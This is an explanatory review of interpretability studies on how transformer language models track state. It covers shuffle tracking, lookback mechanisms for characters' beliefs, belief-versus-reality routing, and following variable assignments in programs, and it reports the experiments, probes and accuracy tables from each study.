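A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that tracking shuffles of five objects needs a number of successive steps that grows with the logarithm of the number of shuffles. If they are right, a transformer will fail on long enough series. The limit doesn't apply to three objects, because parity and a count of rotations are enough to determine their order.

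The result matters beyond shuffling because many other problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the box task. It extends the task to 32 operations and leaves half the boxes empty so that each object undergoes more changes, which should make the task harder for a standard transformer.

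But the limit is high, because an associative scan can combine seven changes in three rounds and a million in twenty. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain why it got only 57% of boxes right after seven operations.

A model can get past the fixed limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it writes down the new state after each change, it can read that state and apply just the next change to it. Every token it writes goes through all the layers, so the number of successive steps it can perform grows with the length of what it writes. Li and colleagues' models predicted the order after every shuffle, but they received only the shuffles as input, so they couldn't read their own predictions back.

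Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out the state regularly also helps because the model doesn't have to rely on information about earlier removals over a long text. In CodeLlama-13B, probes became worse at reading a removal at the box label as the text grew longer, though not at the object.

### Whether the conclusions conflict

Tang and colleagues find that models don't build up states as they read, while Li and colleagues find models that can give the correct state after every shuffle. Training probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues trained their models with a penalty for a wrong order at every position, so the models had to compute a complete state each time. Ordinary pretraining only rewards predicting the next word, which rarely requires the contents of all seven boxes.

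The tasks also differ. Tang and colleagues suggest that their models can avoid tracking because each operation names the object it affects. The last operation that mentions the apple usually determines where the apple is, so the model can find that operation without combining the earlier ones. A shuffle, by contrast, doesn't name any objects, and its effect depends on every shuffle before it.

Explicit names can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and Demberg found no complete update even though their swap sentence names only boxes. But one swap hardly requires an update, since the model can store the exchange and apply it to whichever box the question mentions. With ten overlapping swaps, the model would have to combine them somewhere, and an associative scan would do this efficiently.

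None of the three studies found a model that simulates the changes one at a time from left to right. Their findings differ mainly on how much a model computes before it reads the question, and a pretrained model may well compute more in advance when that is useful. Researchers could test this by giving a capable pretrained model long series of swaps in plain English, with worked examples in the prompt. If probes could then read combined swaps at intermediate tokens, the model would be using something like Li and colleagues' scan without special training.

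## Lookbacks in stories whose characters hold different beliefs

Once a text says that someone moved an object, most questions depend only on its new location. But a character who doesn't know about the move still believes the object is in its old location. The model then needs both locations and has to choose between them when it answers.

Psychologists call the ability to infer what others know, believe or want "theory of mind", and they study it with false-belief tasks. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts.

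In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters believe. Several of them had also studied the circuit that tracks objects in boxes.

### Two characters and two drinks

The researchers wrote a set of stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt says that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

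Some stories don't mention whether the characters can see each other. Others say so outright, for instance that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. This changes one of the four possible answers:

| Question | Visibility not mentioned | Bob can see Carla, Carla can't see Bob |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | Beer | Beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | Unknown | Coffee |
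| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | Coffee | Coffee |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | Unknown | Unknown |

Prakash and colleagues needed new stories because interchange interventions require pairs of texts that differ in one respect, and existing tests rarely allow such pairs. In one story from BigToM, a collection of belief stories, someone opens a gate and causes a flood. If an experimenter edits the story so that the gate stays closed, the rest of it makes no sense.

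Many models did badly on CausalToM, especially when the text mentioned visibility:

| Model | Visibility not mentioned | Visibility stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before instruction tuning | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 52.7% | 38.8% |

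The researchers studied the first three models, the only ones that scored above 80% in both conditions. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism they found is the one that produces its correct answers.

Each container in these stories is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it, and nobody holds a false belief. The stories therefore test whether a model can distinguish a character who knows the contents from one who doesn't, which is easier than tracking a false belief like Sally's.

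### How a lookback works

Prakash and colleagues call the pattern they found a lookback. It has five steps:

1. An early token contains a reference, such as an order index.
2. Attention copies the reference to a later token that also contains information the model may need. This copy is the address, and the information next to it is the payload.
3. Attention copies the same reference to another token, later still, where it serves as the pointer.
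4. An attention head computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. The two match, so the head attends to the token with the address.
5. The head copies the payload from there to the token with the pointer.

The pointer and the address can be different vectors, as long as the query and key that the head computes from them have a large dot product. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' reflexive pointers work by the same kind of match.

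Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce this pattern. A model reading a story has no information about which question will follow. It can store addresses next to anything that may matter and retrieve the right item once the question arrives, which is less wasteful than working out every possible answer in advance.

### From the question to "coffee"

Take the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" By the end of the story, the model has given each character, container and drink an order index. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. The model copies the indices of the character and container to the drink, which comes last in its clause:

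| Token | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| "beer" | Character 1, container 1 | Drink 1 |
| "coffee" | Character 2, container 2 | Drink 2 |

The model copies the index 2 from the earlier mentions of "Carla" and "cup" to the same words in the question, and from there to the last token of the prompt. The pointer there, "character 2, container 2", matches the address at "coffee", and attention retrieves the payload "drink 2". This step, the binding lookback, retrieves only an order index, so the last token does not yet contain the word "coffee".

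In the answer lookback, the index "drink 2" becomes the pointer. The token "coffee" has the same index as its address and the word itself as its payload. The model finds this token and copies the word to the output.

If the question is what Carla believes the *bottle* contains, the pointer is "character 2, container 1". Neither drink has that address, so the answer should be "unknown". Prakash and colleagues wrote their hypothesis as a short program, but the program has no instruction for a pointer that matches no address. The hypothesis therefore explains how the model finds a drink better than it explains how the model answers "unknown".

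### Testing the two lookbacks

The researchers began with the last step. They replaced the last token's activation in the original story with the one from a second story, one layer at a time. In the second story, for example, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is about Carla and the cup in both stories, so the answer is "coffee" in the original and "tea" in the second.

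- If the activation contains the finished answer, the model should output "tea".
- If it contains the index "drink 1", the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original.
- If it contains Carla's name, the answer should stay "coffee".

Patching layers 34 to 52 produced the output "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea". The answer lookback therefore occurs between layers 52 and 56. "Beer" is the more informative result because the model would not give that answer for either story without the patch.

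To test the binding lookback, the researchers swapped the two clauses without changing any words. "Beer" still belongs to Bob and the bottle in both versions, but it comes first in one and second in the other. They then replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same drink in the other version. A question about Carla and the cup now led to "beer", because the new activation at "beer" had the address "character 2, container 2". If the model had stored Bob's name at "beer", the replacement would have made no difference.

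In another experiment, the researchers looked for the source of the indices. They gave Bob and the bottle the activations they have when they come second, gave Carla and the cup the activations they have when they come first, and froze the activations at the drinks. The question about Carla then carried the index 1, and the model retrieved "beer". Without the freeze, the new indices also reached the drinks, so the pointer and address changed together and the answer mostly stayed the same.

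| What the experiment locates | Activations replaced | Layers with the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order indices of characters and containers | Names and containers in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | Drinks in the story | 33–38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | Last token | 34–52 |
| The answer itself | Last token | After 56 |

The last intervention succeeded in all 80 cases. Prakash and colleagues show the other success rates as curves and describe the effect in layers 34 to 52 as consistent.

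It isn't clear why replacing the drinks has the strongest effect in layers 33 to 38. On this account, the model still uses each drink's order index as an address when it looks up the answer in layers 52 to 56, so replacing the index at the drinks should work until then.

The researchers also replaced only a subspace of each activation. They chose the subspace with the masking method from the box experiments, applied to directions instead of heads. At the last token, replacing the subspace worked as well as replacing the full vector.

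Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the order index is blurred in the middle of long lists, but a story with two characters has no middle. Prakash and colleagues repeated their own experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and found the same two lookbacks. A story with twenty characters might give a different result.

### When one character can see the other

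If Bob can see Carla, he also knows about the coffee. But the address at "coffee" refers only to Carla and the cup, so a pointer for Bob and the cup doesn't match it. Prakash and colleagues propose a third step, the visibility lookback.

When the text says that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates a "visibility ID" for this relation. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. When they match, the question's tokens receive information about Carla, probably her order index. The model can then find the drink bound to Carla even though the question is about Bob.

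The researchers took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla, so the answer is "unknown", and replaced activations with ones from a story in which the observer can see the other character.

| Activations replaced | Layers where the model names the drink |
|---|---|
| Sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Neither replacement works by itself in layers 24 to 31. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the pointer and the address. Changing only the visibility sentences leaves the old pointer in the question, and changing only the question leaves the old address in the visibility sentences.

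A simpler explanation also fits. The model may move the information gradually from the visibility sentences to the question, in which case part of it would be in each place for several layers, and changing only one part may not be enough. The answer lookback has stronger support because the patched model gave an answer that only a change of index would predict. Here, any transfer of the visibility information would produce the predicted answer.

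The payload's contents are also uncertain. To investigate, the researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to the first, to the clause about the observed character, or to both. Accuracy fell each time, so the model needs information that the second sentence takes from this earlier text. The researchers speculate that this information is the observed character's order index. Stories with only two characters aren't enough to tell, because "the other one" would work just as well as "character 2".

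Stories with a third character would distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about three characters when visibility mattered. Identifying the payload this way would require a more capable model.

### The same steps in other models and stories

Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results in the experiments on full activations. The researchers did not test subspaces in these models because of the compute required.

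They also ran the experiments they could on BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs. In Llama-3-70B, the last token contained the order index of the answer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59, close to the ranges in CausalToM. Replacing the activations of the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, and replacing those of the question worked after layer 26.

However, at the last token, the model represented the order index of the answer in quite different subspaces for CausalToM and BigToM. An experimenter who has found the index in one kind of story therefore can't assume that the same subspace will contain it in another. By contrast, Feng and Steinhardt found that binding vectors from one task mostly work in another. Prakash and colleagues call the evidence from BigToM preliminary, since they couldn't repeat all their experiments on it.

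### Belief and reality in the same text

The restaurant stories never pair a character's belief with a conflicting fact about the same container, so they can't show how a model keeps the two apart. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

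They worked mainly with Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each kind of question, they trained a subspace so that copying its contents from another text would make the model answer with that text's colour. They then tested each subspace on the other kind of question. Transfer between belief and reality questions was 0.87 to 0.95 in the three main models, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the original kind of question.

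Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot. It determines which colour the model gives as its answer, but not whether that colour is Anna's belief or a fact. They describe making the swap at the token where the model answers. A subspace there might hold the finished word "blue", which would work for both questions. But the transfer held in layers as early as a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, where a finished answer is less likely.

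The models must therefore distinguish belief from reality in some other way. The researchers looked for this distinction in the activation at the last token of the question. They took part of the activation at the same position in a second text, about someone's belief that a different object is green, and inserted it into the unfinished sentence "The cup is". The models normally completed this sentence with the true colour.

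- If the model still answers "red", the inserted part has no effect.
- If it answers "green", the part contains a colour.
- If it answers "blue", the part selects Anna's belief about the cup without supplying a colour.

The answer was "blue" every time. A corresponding insertion from a text about reality always changed answers about Anna's belief to "red". Steele and colleagues call the subspaces responsible "routers", one for belief and one for reality. Using either in place of the other produced at most 0.28 of the effect.

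In a further test, they removed the routers without inserting anything. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses these directions when it processes ordinary text.

As a control, inserting the belief component into a question that is already about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers. The researchers attribute this to the inserted activations differing slightly from any the model would produce for such a question.

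### Whether routing contradicts lookbacks

A text can state a character's belief directly or leave the model to infer it. In another text that Steele and colleagues used, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so the model should complete "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue". When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 99% of the time. When a text stated the belief directly, adding information about visibility never changed the model's answer.

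Stated and inferred beliefs use much the same value slot. In models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on one kind of belief kept 0.74 to 0.97 of its original effect when applied to the other. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses a lookback to work out an inferred belief, but puts a stated belief into the slot directly.

This refines the account in Prakash and colleagues by adding a case that needs no visibility lookback and a step at the question that selects between belief and reality. But it is only weak evidence for the lookbacks themselves, because the experiment with the painters changed the text instead of editing the activations directly. The experiment shows that the answer depends on who saw what, without showing that the model finds the answer by matching a pointer with an address.

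The value slot need not conflict with the claim that each drink carries an address for a particular character, since a payload can be separate from its address. A probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified with perfect accuracy whether each came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. This information lies outside the subspace that controls the colour.

Steele and colleagues raise the possibility that a router is the pointer that matches this information. They say that testing this would require interventions on queries and keys, whereas they changed only the residual stream.

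The routers also work for contexts other than belief. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues trained subspaces to switch between reality and a painting, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. A subspace trained on one type of context largely controlled the others, with transfer scores of 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families, and this held for belief too. A model may therefore keep Anna's belief separate from the facts much as it keeps a portrait separate from its subject. This general mechanism would still be useful for reasoning about minds.

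### Could statistical cues explain the answers?

A model might answer a belief question correctly without tracking what any character knows. It could repeat the last location in the text, or the only one. It could also rely on people often writing "John thinks" when John is wrong.

Steele and colleagues show that such shortcuts can be misleading. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned a single colour, which it could copy, but 28% when the text also mentioned the true colour. Guessing between the two colours would have given 50%.

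Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages closer to the Sally story, made from 12 scenarios. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it while the first is either present or away. The passage ends with "thinks the book is in the" or "looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the models' probabilities for the old and new locations. They also varied which location the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last.

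Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points.

The models leaned towards the old location more with "thinks" than with "looks for", even when the character had seen the move. People showed the same effect, about as strongly as the average model. But whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the models.

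Part of a model's success on false-belief stories may well come from the word "thinks". The word can't explain all of it, because a model that always chose the old location after "thinks" would be wrong whenever the character had seen the move, and fourteen models changed their preference in the right direction when the wording stayed the same.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the lookback experiments, scored 73.4% on these passages, over 20 points below its score on the restaurant stories without visibility statements. Part of the gap may come from the format. The restaurant prompts explain the rules, whereas the passages give no instructions, so the model has to infer that someone who is out of the room sees nothing. But when Trott and colleagues rephrased the test as a question for 21 smaller instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%.

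The study by Trott and colleagues cannot show whether a model that answers correctly uses a cue or a mechanism such as a lookback. They use the models to estimate how much anyone could learn from the statistics of language. Anything a model learns from text counts towards that estimate, including a general procedure for tracking who saw what.

The interventions are better evidence on this point. When Prakash and colleagues exchanged activations at the same drinks between two versions of a story, the model's answer changed even though the text it read did not. A preference for certain words or for the last location wouldn't predict this change. So Llama-3-70B does seem to follow a procedure in the restaurant stories. In other texts, it may still rely on cues, particularly where that procedure fails.

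*Mechanist* (2026), a paper about an AI system that searches for mechanisms, provides some evidence that smaller models also have specialised components for belief. It reports attention heads in Pythia models whose removal impairs performance on belief tasks, and similar heads in OLMo. As Pythia-1B trained, its performance on these tasks depended increasingly on those heads.

### Tracking who saw what and understanding minds

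The restaurant stories state who can see whom, and the prompt states what follows from that. The model has to combine these facts with the right drink, but it doesn't have to infer anything from a glance, a motive or a lie. Prakash and colleagues caution that they are describing computations and that their findings don't imply humanlike cognition.

A model that tracks knowledge correctly under one framing can fail under another. Steele and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what one character thinks another believes. It scored 88% when the text stated the first belief outright. When the story was about a moved object, its score fell to between 57% and 65%, and its answers were mostly guesses based on the order of the locations.

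Questions about several layers of belief often demand no more than simpler questions do. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the last move together, the answer is the cake's actual location. The researchers counted how many separate events a reader needs to work out what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on through the layers. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions needed four events.

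They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and asked newer models to answer directly.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

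These scores don't show that people have an ability the models lack. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories correctly answered only about 9% of the questions with four or five layers. Answering them takes a good memory as well as an understanding of other minds.

In another test by You and colleagues, each model converted a story into a list of events, recording who saw each one and who was aware of that. An ordinary program then looked up the latest relevant event for every layer. This method averaged 76.6% accuracy on the written narratives, compared with 55.2% when the models reasoned step by step in writing. The models could evidently extract much of the information about who saw what, but often failed to combine it. A lookback explains how a model fetches one such fact, but Prakash and colleagues' experiments don't show how a model would chain several lookbacks, using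 the result from one character's perspective in the next.

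## Following chains of variable assignments in programs

To work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks, a model has to use the result of one lookup in the next. Following variable assignments in a program is a simpler form of the same task. After the lines "a = 5", "b = a" and "c = b", the value of c is 5, although no line assigns 5 to c directly. A model has to go from c to b, from b to a and from a to 5. Programmers call following a name to the value it stands for dereferencing.

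In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer only on following chains of variable assignments, so they could study the mechanism as it developed.

### Programs with distractors

Each program has 17 lines. Each of the first 16 sets a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last is a query for a variable's value, such as "#c:". The variables are the 26 lowercase letters, and every character is one token. The queried variable is one to four steps, or hops, away from its digit, with equal numbers of programs at each distance. The remaining lines are distractors, some of which form separate chains while others branch off the queried variable's chain.

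In early experiments with simpler programs, models learned shortcuts. For example, if the queried variable usually belongs to the longest chain, a model can give that chain's digit without following any links. Wu and colleagues therefore generated programs with several long chains. Each new line has a 30% chance of containing a digit. Otherwise it extends an existing chain, chosen with a probability proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three lines is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one.

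The model has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, each with eight attention heads. It learned from 450,000 programs and saw no other text.

### Three phases of training

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but almost at random |
| 2 | 1,200–14,000 | About 56% | Favours digits from the first two lines |
| 3 | 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

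In the second phase, the model mostly answered with the digit on line 1, or with the digit on line 2 if there was one. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. These shortcuts often worked because long chains take up many lines, so they tend to start near the top. They helped least with one-hop programs, where the digit can be on any line.

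Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. In another run, the researchers left 10% of the variable-digit combinations out of the training data and tested the model on them. Its accuracy hardly differed, so it hadn't simply memorised pairs such as "a = 5".

### One program through the layers

This shortened program has one distractor chain, made up of d and e:

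```
d = 8
e = d
a = 5
b = a
c = b
#c:
```

The answer is 5, but the line-1 shortcut gives 8. We can trace how the fully trained model gets 5 with an interchange intervention. We run the model on a second program that has "a = 7" instead of "a = 5", then copy an activation from that run into the run on the original program. If the answer changes to 7, the copied activation held the digit that the model uses for its answer.

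Wu and colleagues did this at every link of many chains. They also replaced the outputs of single heads, using programs whose answer came after line 2. For a three-hop program like this one, their results give roughly the route below, where head 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6, counting both from zero.

| Where the 5 is | Layer | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| "5" in "a = 5" | Up to 6 | – |
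| "a" in "b = a" | 7–8 | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| "b" in "c = b" | 8–9 | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| "c" in "#c:" | 10 | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| ":" in "#c:" | After 11 | 11.2, 11.3, 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in two of these moves, which suggests that the model represents the digit in a similar way at different links.

At "b = a", the model has to fetch the digit from "a = 5" rather than "d = 8". It can do so if the token "5" also holds the name "a", which comes before it on the same line. To test this, Wu and colleagues examined the tokens to the right of the equals signs and found ten principal components that best predicted the digit and 26 others that best predicted the name on the left. They then swapped each set of components between programs that differed in the digit or the name. These interventions succeeded 92% of the time for digits and 87% for names.

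The token "5" therefore works like a memory cell with a name and contents. In Prakash and colleagues' terms for lookbacks, the stored name is the address, the digit is the payload, and the "a" in "b = a" is the pointer. However, Wu and colleagues didn't change queries and keys separately, so they didn't test the match between pointer and address.

Wu and colleagues also trained probes at the end of each line to read out the values of all the variables assigned so far. The best probes got 31% of the values right, and got all of them right only 9% of the time. A probe that succeeded only after the first line, when just one variable has been assigned, would already get all of them right about 6% of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer.

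This can't be quite right, because the query comes last, so the activations on the earlier lines are the same whichever variable the program asks about. If the program also had the lines "f = 2" and "g = f", the model would have to move the 2 to the line "g = f" in case the query was about g. The model therefore seems to work out the other chains too and to store one result on each line, so a probe on a single token would miss most of them.

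### What became of the shortcut

The finished model still uses the line-1 shortcut. When a chain of two or more hops starts on line 1, layer 1 moves the digit directly to the colon, skipping the links in between. From the second phase to the end of training, replacing the colon's activation at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of such programs. The line-2 shortcut disappeared, and the model learned to follow chains that start on line 2 as well.

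According to Wu and colleagues, the model built its chain-following mechanism on top of the shortcut and overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. In our example, the 5 that arrives at the colon in the last layer has to outweigh the 8 from line 1. In a common account of such sudden improvements, by contrast, a network discards its early heuristics once it finds a general solution.

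The model also depends on the shortcut. When the researchers varied the length of the programs from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high if the answer was on line 2 or later, but fell sharply if it was on line 1 and the program was shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. If the model's general mechanism could also fetch the digit from line 1, accuracy would have stayed high in those programs too. That mechanism apparently covers only the programs that the shortcut doesn't, a gap that can't be seen in the model's 99.9% accuracy on programs of the usual length. The transformer that Buzeta and colleagues trained on lists of shapes had a similar weakness.

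### Chains of up to thirteen hops

The training programs had at most four hops, but the model was highly accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. This is puzzling because the route in the table needs about one layer per hop and uses only a few layers.

Part of the explanation may be that the long chains left less room for distractors. In a program of the usual length, a 13-hop chain leaves only three lines for them, so there are few other digits to choose from.

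The model may also combine links before it has the digit. From "b = a" and "c = b" it could infer that c equals a, then fetch the 5 in one step. Combining links in pairs, much like the associative scan that Li and colleagues found in models trained on shuffles, would cover 13 hops in four rounds. The experiments could easily have missed this because they tracked the digit, not the variable names.

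In four-hop programs, the interventions could trace the digit only as far as the second link, although the model answers these programs almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak signals in long chains to the difficulty of the task. But the result also fits the idea that the model had already traced the query back to the second link by name, in which case the digit wouldn't have to pass through the later links. Replacing the names at each link would test this.

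### Matching a value with a variable's name

Two other studies show more directly how a model can match a variable with the token that holds its value, though only for a single hop. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to add numbers modulo 59. Either number could be a variable, as in "b = 17" followed by "b + 19", where the answer is 36.

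In the first layer, each number in an assignment attends to the variable just before it and copies its name. The token that produces the answer copies the two items to be added. In the second layer, this token attends to the number that carries the matching name, and an MLP does the addition. Exoo and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate attention scores for pairs of names, and the score was highest when the names matched. Wu and colleagues lack this evidence about queries and keys, although it comes from one training run.

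The MLP does the same addition whether the text gives a number directly or through a variable. When researchers ran the MLP by itself on every pair of numbers, it gave the right sum 99.94% of the time.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found the same two steps in a model trained on real Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each part of the network has few connections and is easier to understand.

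In one task, the code sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string. Later, the model has to follow the name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. An attention head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the token for the empty set or string. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it with that copy and moves the variable's type to the last token.

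Gao and colleagues inspected the circuit and say they believe the model works this way, but the circuit is less tidy than the others they analysed. The variable in this task is always called "current", so the experiment doesn't show that the circuit could distinguish between two variables.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues hope that ordinary models contain the same circuits, and they devised a way to transfer edits from a sparse model to an ordinary one. They tested it on closing quotation marks and on colons at the ends of lines, but not on variables.

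### Copying values in LLaMA-13B

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) had already looked for the circuits behind variables in an ordinary pretrained model, LLaMA-13B, in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. They gave the model short sums with variables and looked for the components that copy a variable's value to the last token, where the model calculates the answer.

They used a version of the masking method that Prakash and colleagues later applied to objects in boxes to search the model's 1,640 heads and MLPs for a set that meets certain criteria, called desiderata, when patched. Suppose the original text sets x to 23 and y to 14 and asks for x + y, which is 37. The table shows what should happen if the patched components carry the value of x or the finished answer.

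| Change in the other text | Its answer | Output if the patch carries x | Output if the patch carries the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is 51 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| The question is x − y | 9 | 37 | 9 |

Changing the operation can distinguish the two kinds of component, whereas changing the value of x can't, because both kinds then make the model answer 65. When only the operation changes, x is still 23, so replacing a component that holds the value of x should make no difference, while replacing one that holds a finished answer would carry over the 9.

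Davies and colleagues tried the search with the first criterion alone and with both criteria. They trained it on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication too. The scores measure how often the first digit of the output was the one the criterion requires.

| Components patched | New value (+, −) | New operation (+, −) | New value (×) | New operation (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
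| Ten found with the value criterion alone | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten found with both criteria | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With the value criterion alone, the search selected ten MLPs, nine of them in layers 27 to 36. These probably write the finished answer, which is why they fail when the operation changes. With both criteria, it selected nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP. The same heads worked for multiplication, so the model seems to fetch the value the same way whichever operation it then applies.

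The experiment changed only the last token and involved no chains. The heads bring the value of x to that token, but they might find it by the variable's name, its place in the text or a binding ID.

### Following names in larger models

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, plotted attention in a pretrained model, Pythia-1.4B, at three points in training, using code chains such as "a = 42; b = a;" and English chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". In the English chains, each item attended to the one before it throughout training, and by the end the items also attended more to the start of the chain. In code, the same pattern appeared later and was weaker. Zhao and Du attribute the difference to the regular syntax of code, which they think dominates early learning, and to the small share of code in the training data.

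This resembles the step-by-step route in the model Wu and colleagues trained. But these are only attention patterns, and a head can attend to a link without affecting the answer.

Zhao and Du removed attention heads from two larger models, though the task, filling in a missing variable in real code, did not involve chains. They removed the eight heads that attended most strongly from the uses of a variable to its definition.

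| Model and language | Score | Without these eight heads | Without eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

The chosen heads matter more than random ones in every row, but Qwen still fills in more than 80% of the variables without them. Either other heads do the same job, or the surrounding code is often enough to identify the variable.

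The best link between the small models and the pretrained ones comes from work on ordinary sentences. In the lexical retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, the representation of the token "tea" contains the name "Tim", just as the representation of "5" contains "a" here. The line-1 shortcut is a crude form of positional retrieval. So the single step from a name to its value probably works much the same way in both the small and the pretrained models.

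It is less clear whether a pretrained model would work out every chain before it reads a question. Wu and colleagues' model had no other task, whereas a language model reading a long file would rarely need most of the results. We could test this by giving a code model the program "a = 5; b = a; c = b", changing the 5 to a 7 in its activations at "b = a", and then asking for the value of c.

### When the answer is readable but not usable

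A pretrained model can also contain the right value and still give the wrong answer. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters on short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. None of the programs tests plain chains of assignments, but some pass a value through functions or containers, which also takes several hops.

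At each layer, Chen and colleagues trained a probe to read the answer from the last token's activation. They also copied that activation into a prompt that contained only the question, without the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. If the probe succeeds but the model doesn't, the activation contains the answer in a form that the later layers can't yet use.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before it was usable, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. A probe can be right at an early layer by luck, which would exaggerate the gap, but the main findings held when the probe had to be right at two or three layers in a row.

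The answer became usable and reached the output in 61% of programs with one function call, but in only 2.5% of those with three nested calls. The probes could first read the answer at about the same layer in both cases, but it became usable in 79% of the one-call programs and 40% of the three-call programs. Each function in these programs can also change the value, so the difficulty doesn't come only from following names.

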